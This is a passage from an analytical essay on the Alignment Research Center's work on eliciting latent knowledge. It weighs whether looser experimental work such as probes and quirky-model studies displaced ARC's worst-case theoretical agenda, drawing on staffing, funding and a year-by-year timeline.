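ARC's staff does not appear to have shrunk since it posed the problem, when two people worked there. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, estimates that 1 to 10 full-time equivalents work on ARC's approach, and describes that approach's target as the worst case. In August 2026 ARC was hiring, and Christiano expected it to grow rapidly. It was also looking for someone to automate more of its research with AI, so staff numbers will become a poorer guide to how much work it does.

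Testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is distinct from loose ELK, grew into a much larger field than work on the worst-case problem. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) put the number of people doing this testing at 13 within ARC and about 50 elsewhere. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated more than 100. ARC's testing group later became a separate organisation, METR. Matolcsi says the group's work had always been completely separate from the theory, so even this growth may not have taken anything away from the theorists' work.

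Christiano, ARC's best-known theorist, left for a time to work for the US government. A biography on the website of the research programme MATS describes him as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who had "previously" run ARC. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026, his government work included evaluating advanced models. The theory's founder therefore left it to work on evaluation and policy, not on experiments with probes.

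Evidence about funding is scarce. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gave ARC funding for *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind ARC's main recent result, so at least one government body has funded the theory. Open Philanthropy helped fund the quirky-models paper in 2023, but there is no public evidence that it or any other funder did so instead of supporting work on the strict problem.

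Christiano believes that the safety community undervalues research like ARC's. *Returning to ARC* sorts most current alignment research into three kinds: influencing how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. Christiano calls this great work that many people should do, but sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and wants ARC to prepare an alternative. Probes and other loose ELK methods would be a small part of the third kind. A commenter thought the list was too generous, saying that most of the field's effort went into building training environments that reward good behaviour. On either account, loose ELK takes up at most a small share of researchers' time.

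ARC may also have received less attention because it explained its work so little. Soon after arriving, Matolcsi volunteered to write public accounts of the agenda, but kept postponing them because Christiano and Xu had a fuller picture of it that Matolcsi never managed to reproduce. Matolcsi thinks this is a big part of why ARC published so little about its plans. Researchers outside ARC would have found it easier to download a set of quirky models and study those than to join the work on ARC's agenda.

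ARC lost credit most clearly in *MechELK*, which names the quirky-models paper as the origin of ELK. Most of the other papers with "eliciting latent knowledge" in their titles cite ARC's report.

Few other groups work on the strict problem. Friedl and colleagues returned to it in 2026 with their proof about training on behaviour. Redwood Research developed another possible definition of "explanation", called causal scrubbing, which Christiano thought could serve the same purpose as ARC's. Christiano also considers the most ambitious interpretability research, which tries to understand networks completely, to be closely related to ARC's agenda. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he described both approaches as extremely hard and said it was understandable that people were trying something more pragmatic.

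### Which change came first

If loose work displaced strict work, the strict work should have declined after the loose work spread, and not before.

| Year | ARC's research | Looser work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Narrows its work on ELK to anomaly detection | Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) appears at the end of the year |
| 2023 | Continues to look for formal explanations | Quirky models and the measurement-tampering benchmark |
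| 2024 | Still lists ELK as a central problem | Attempts to repair CCS |
| 2025 | Turns to outperforming random sampling | Two studies of models that keep secrets |
| 2026 | Leaves anomaly detection mostly on the back burner, but plans to hire | Two experimental papers with the full phrase in their titles |

The order of events does not fit very well with the idea that looser work displaced the worst-case problem. ARC had already narrowed its approach before CCS appeared, and ELK remained one of its two central problems through the first two years of looser work. The main change came in 2025. Neyman's reasons were that the new goal was more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications, and that most of ARC's recent progress had come from pursuing it.

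Timing alone cannot rule out displacement, because ARC's history records only the people who joined. It would not include a student who read about CCS in 2023, started training probes and never considered applying to ARC, or a donor who assumed from the titles of experimental papers that plenty of people were already working on ELK. Researchers may also have chosen easier versions because they had seen ARC try hard and fail to solve the strict problem. More capable models could have encouraged both the experimental work and the move away from the strict problem, by giving experimenters better material and making theorists feel they had less time.

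Records from the years when the looser work spread would be more informative. ARC could compare, year by year, how many people applied and where those who turned down its offers went. Funders could check whether they rejected proposals for theoretical work on ELK while paying for experiments under the same name.
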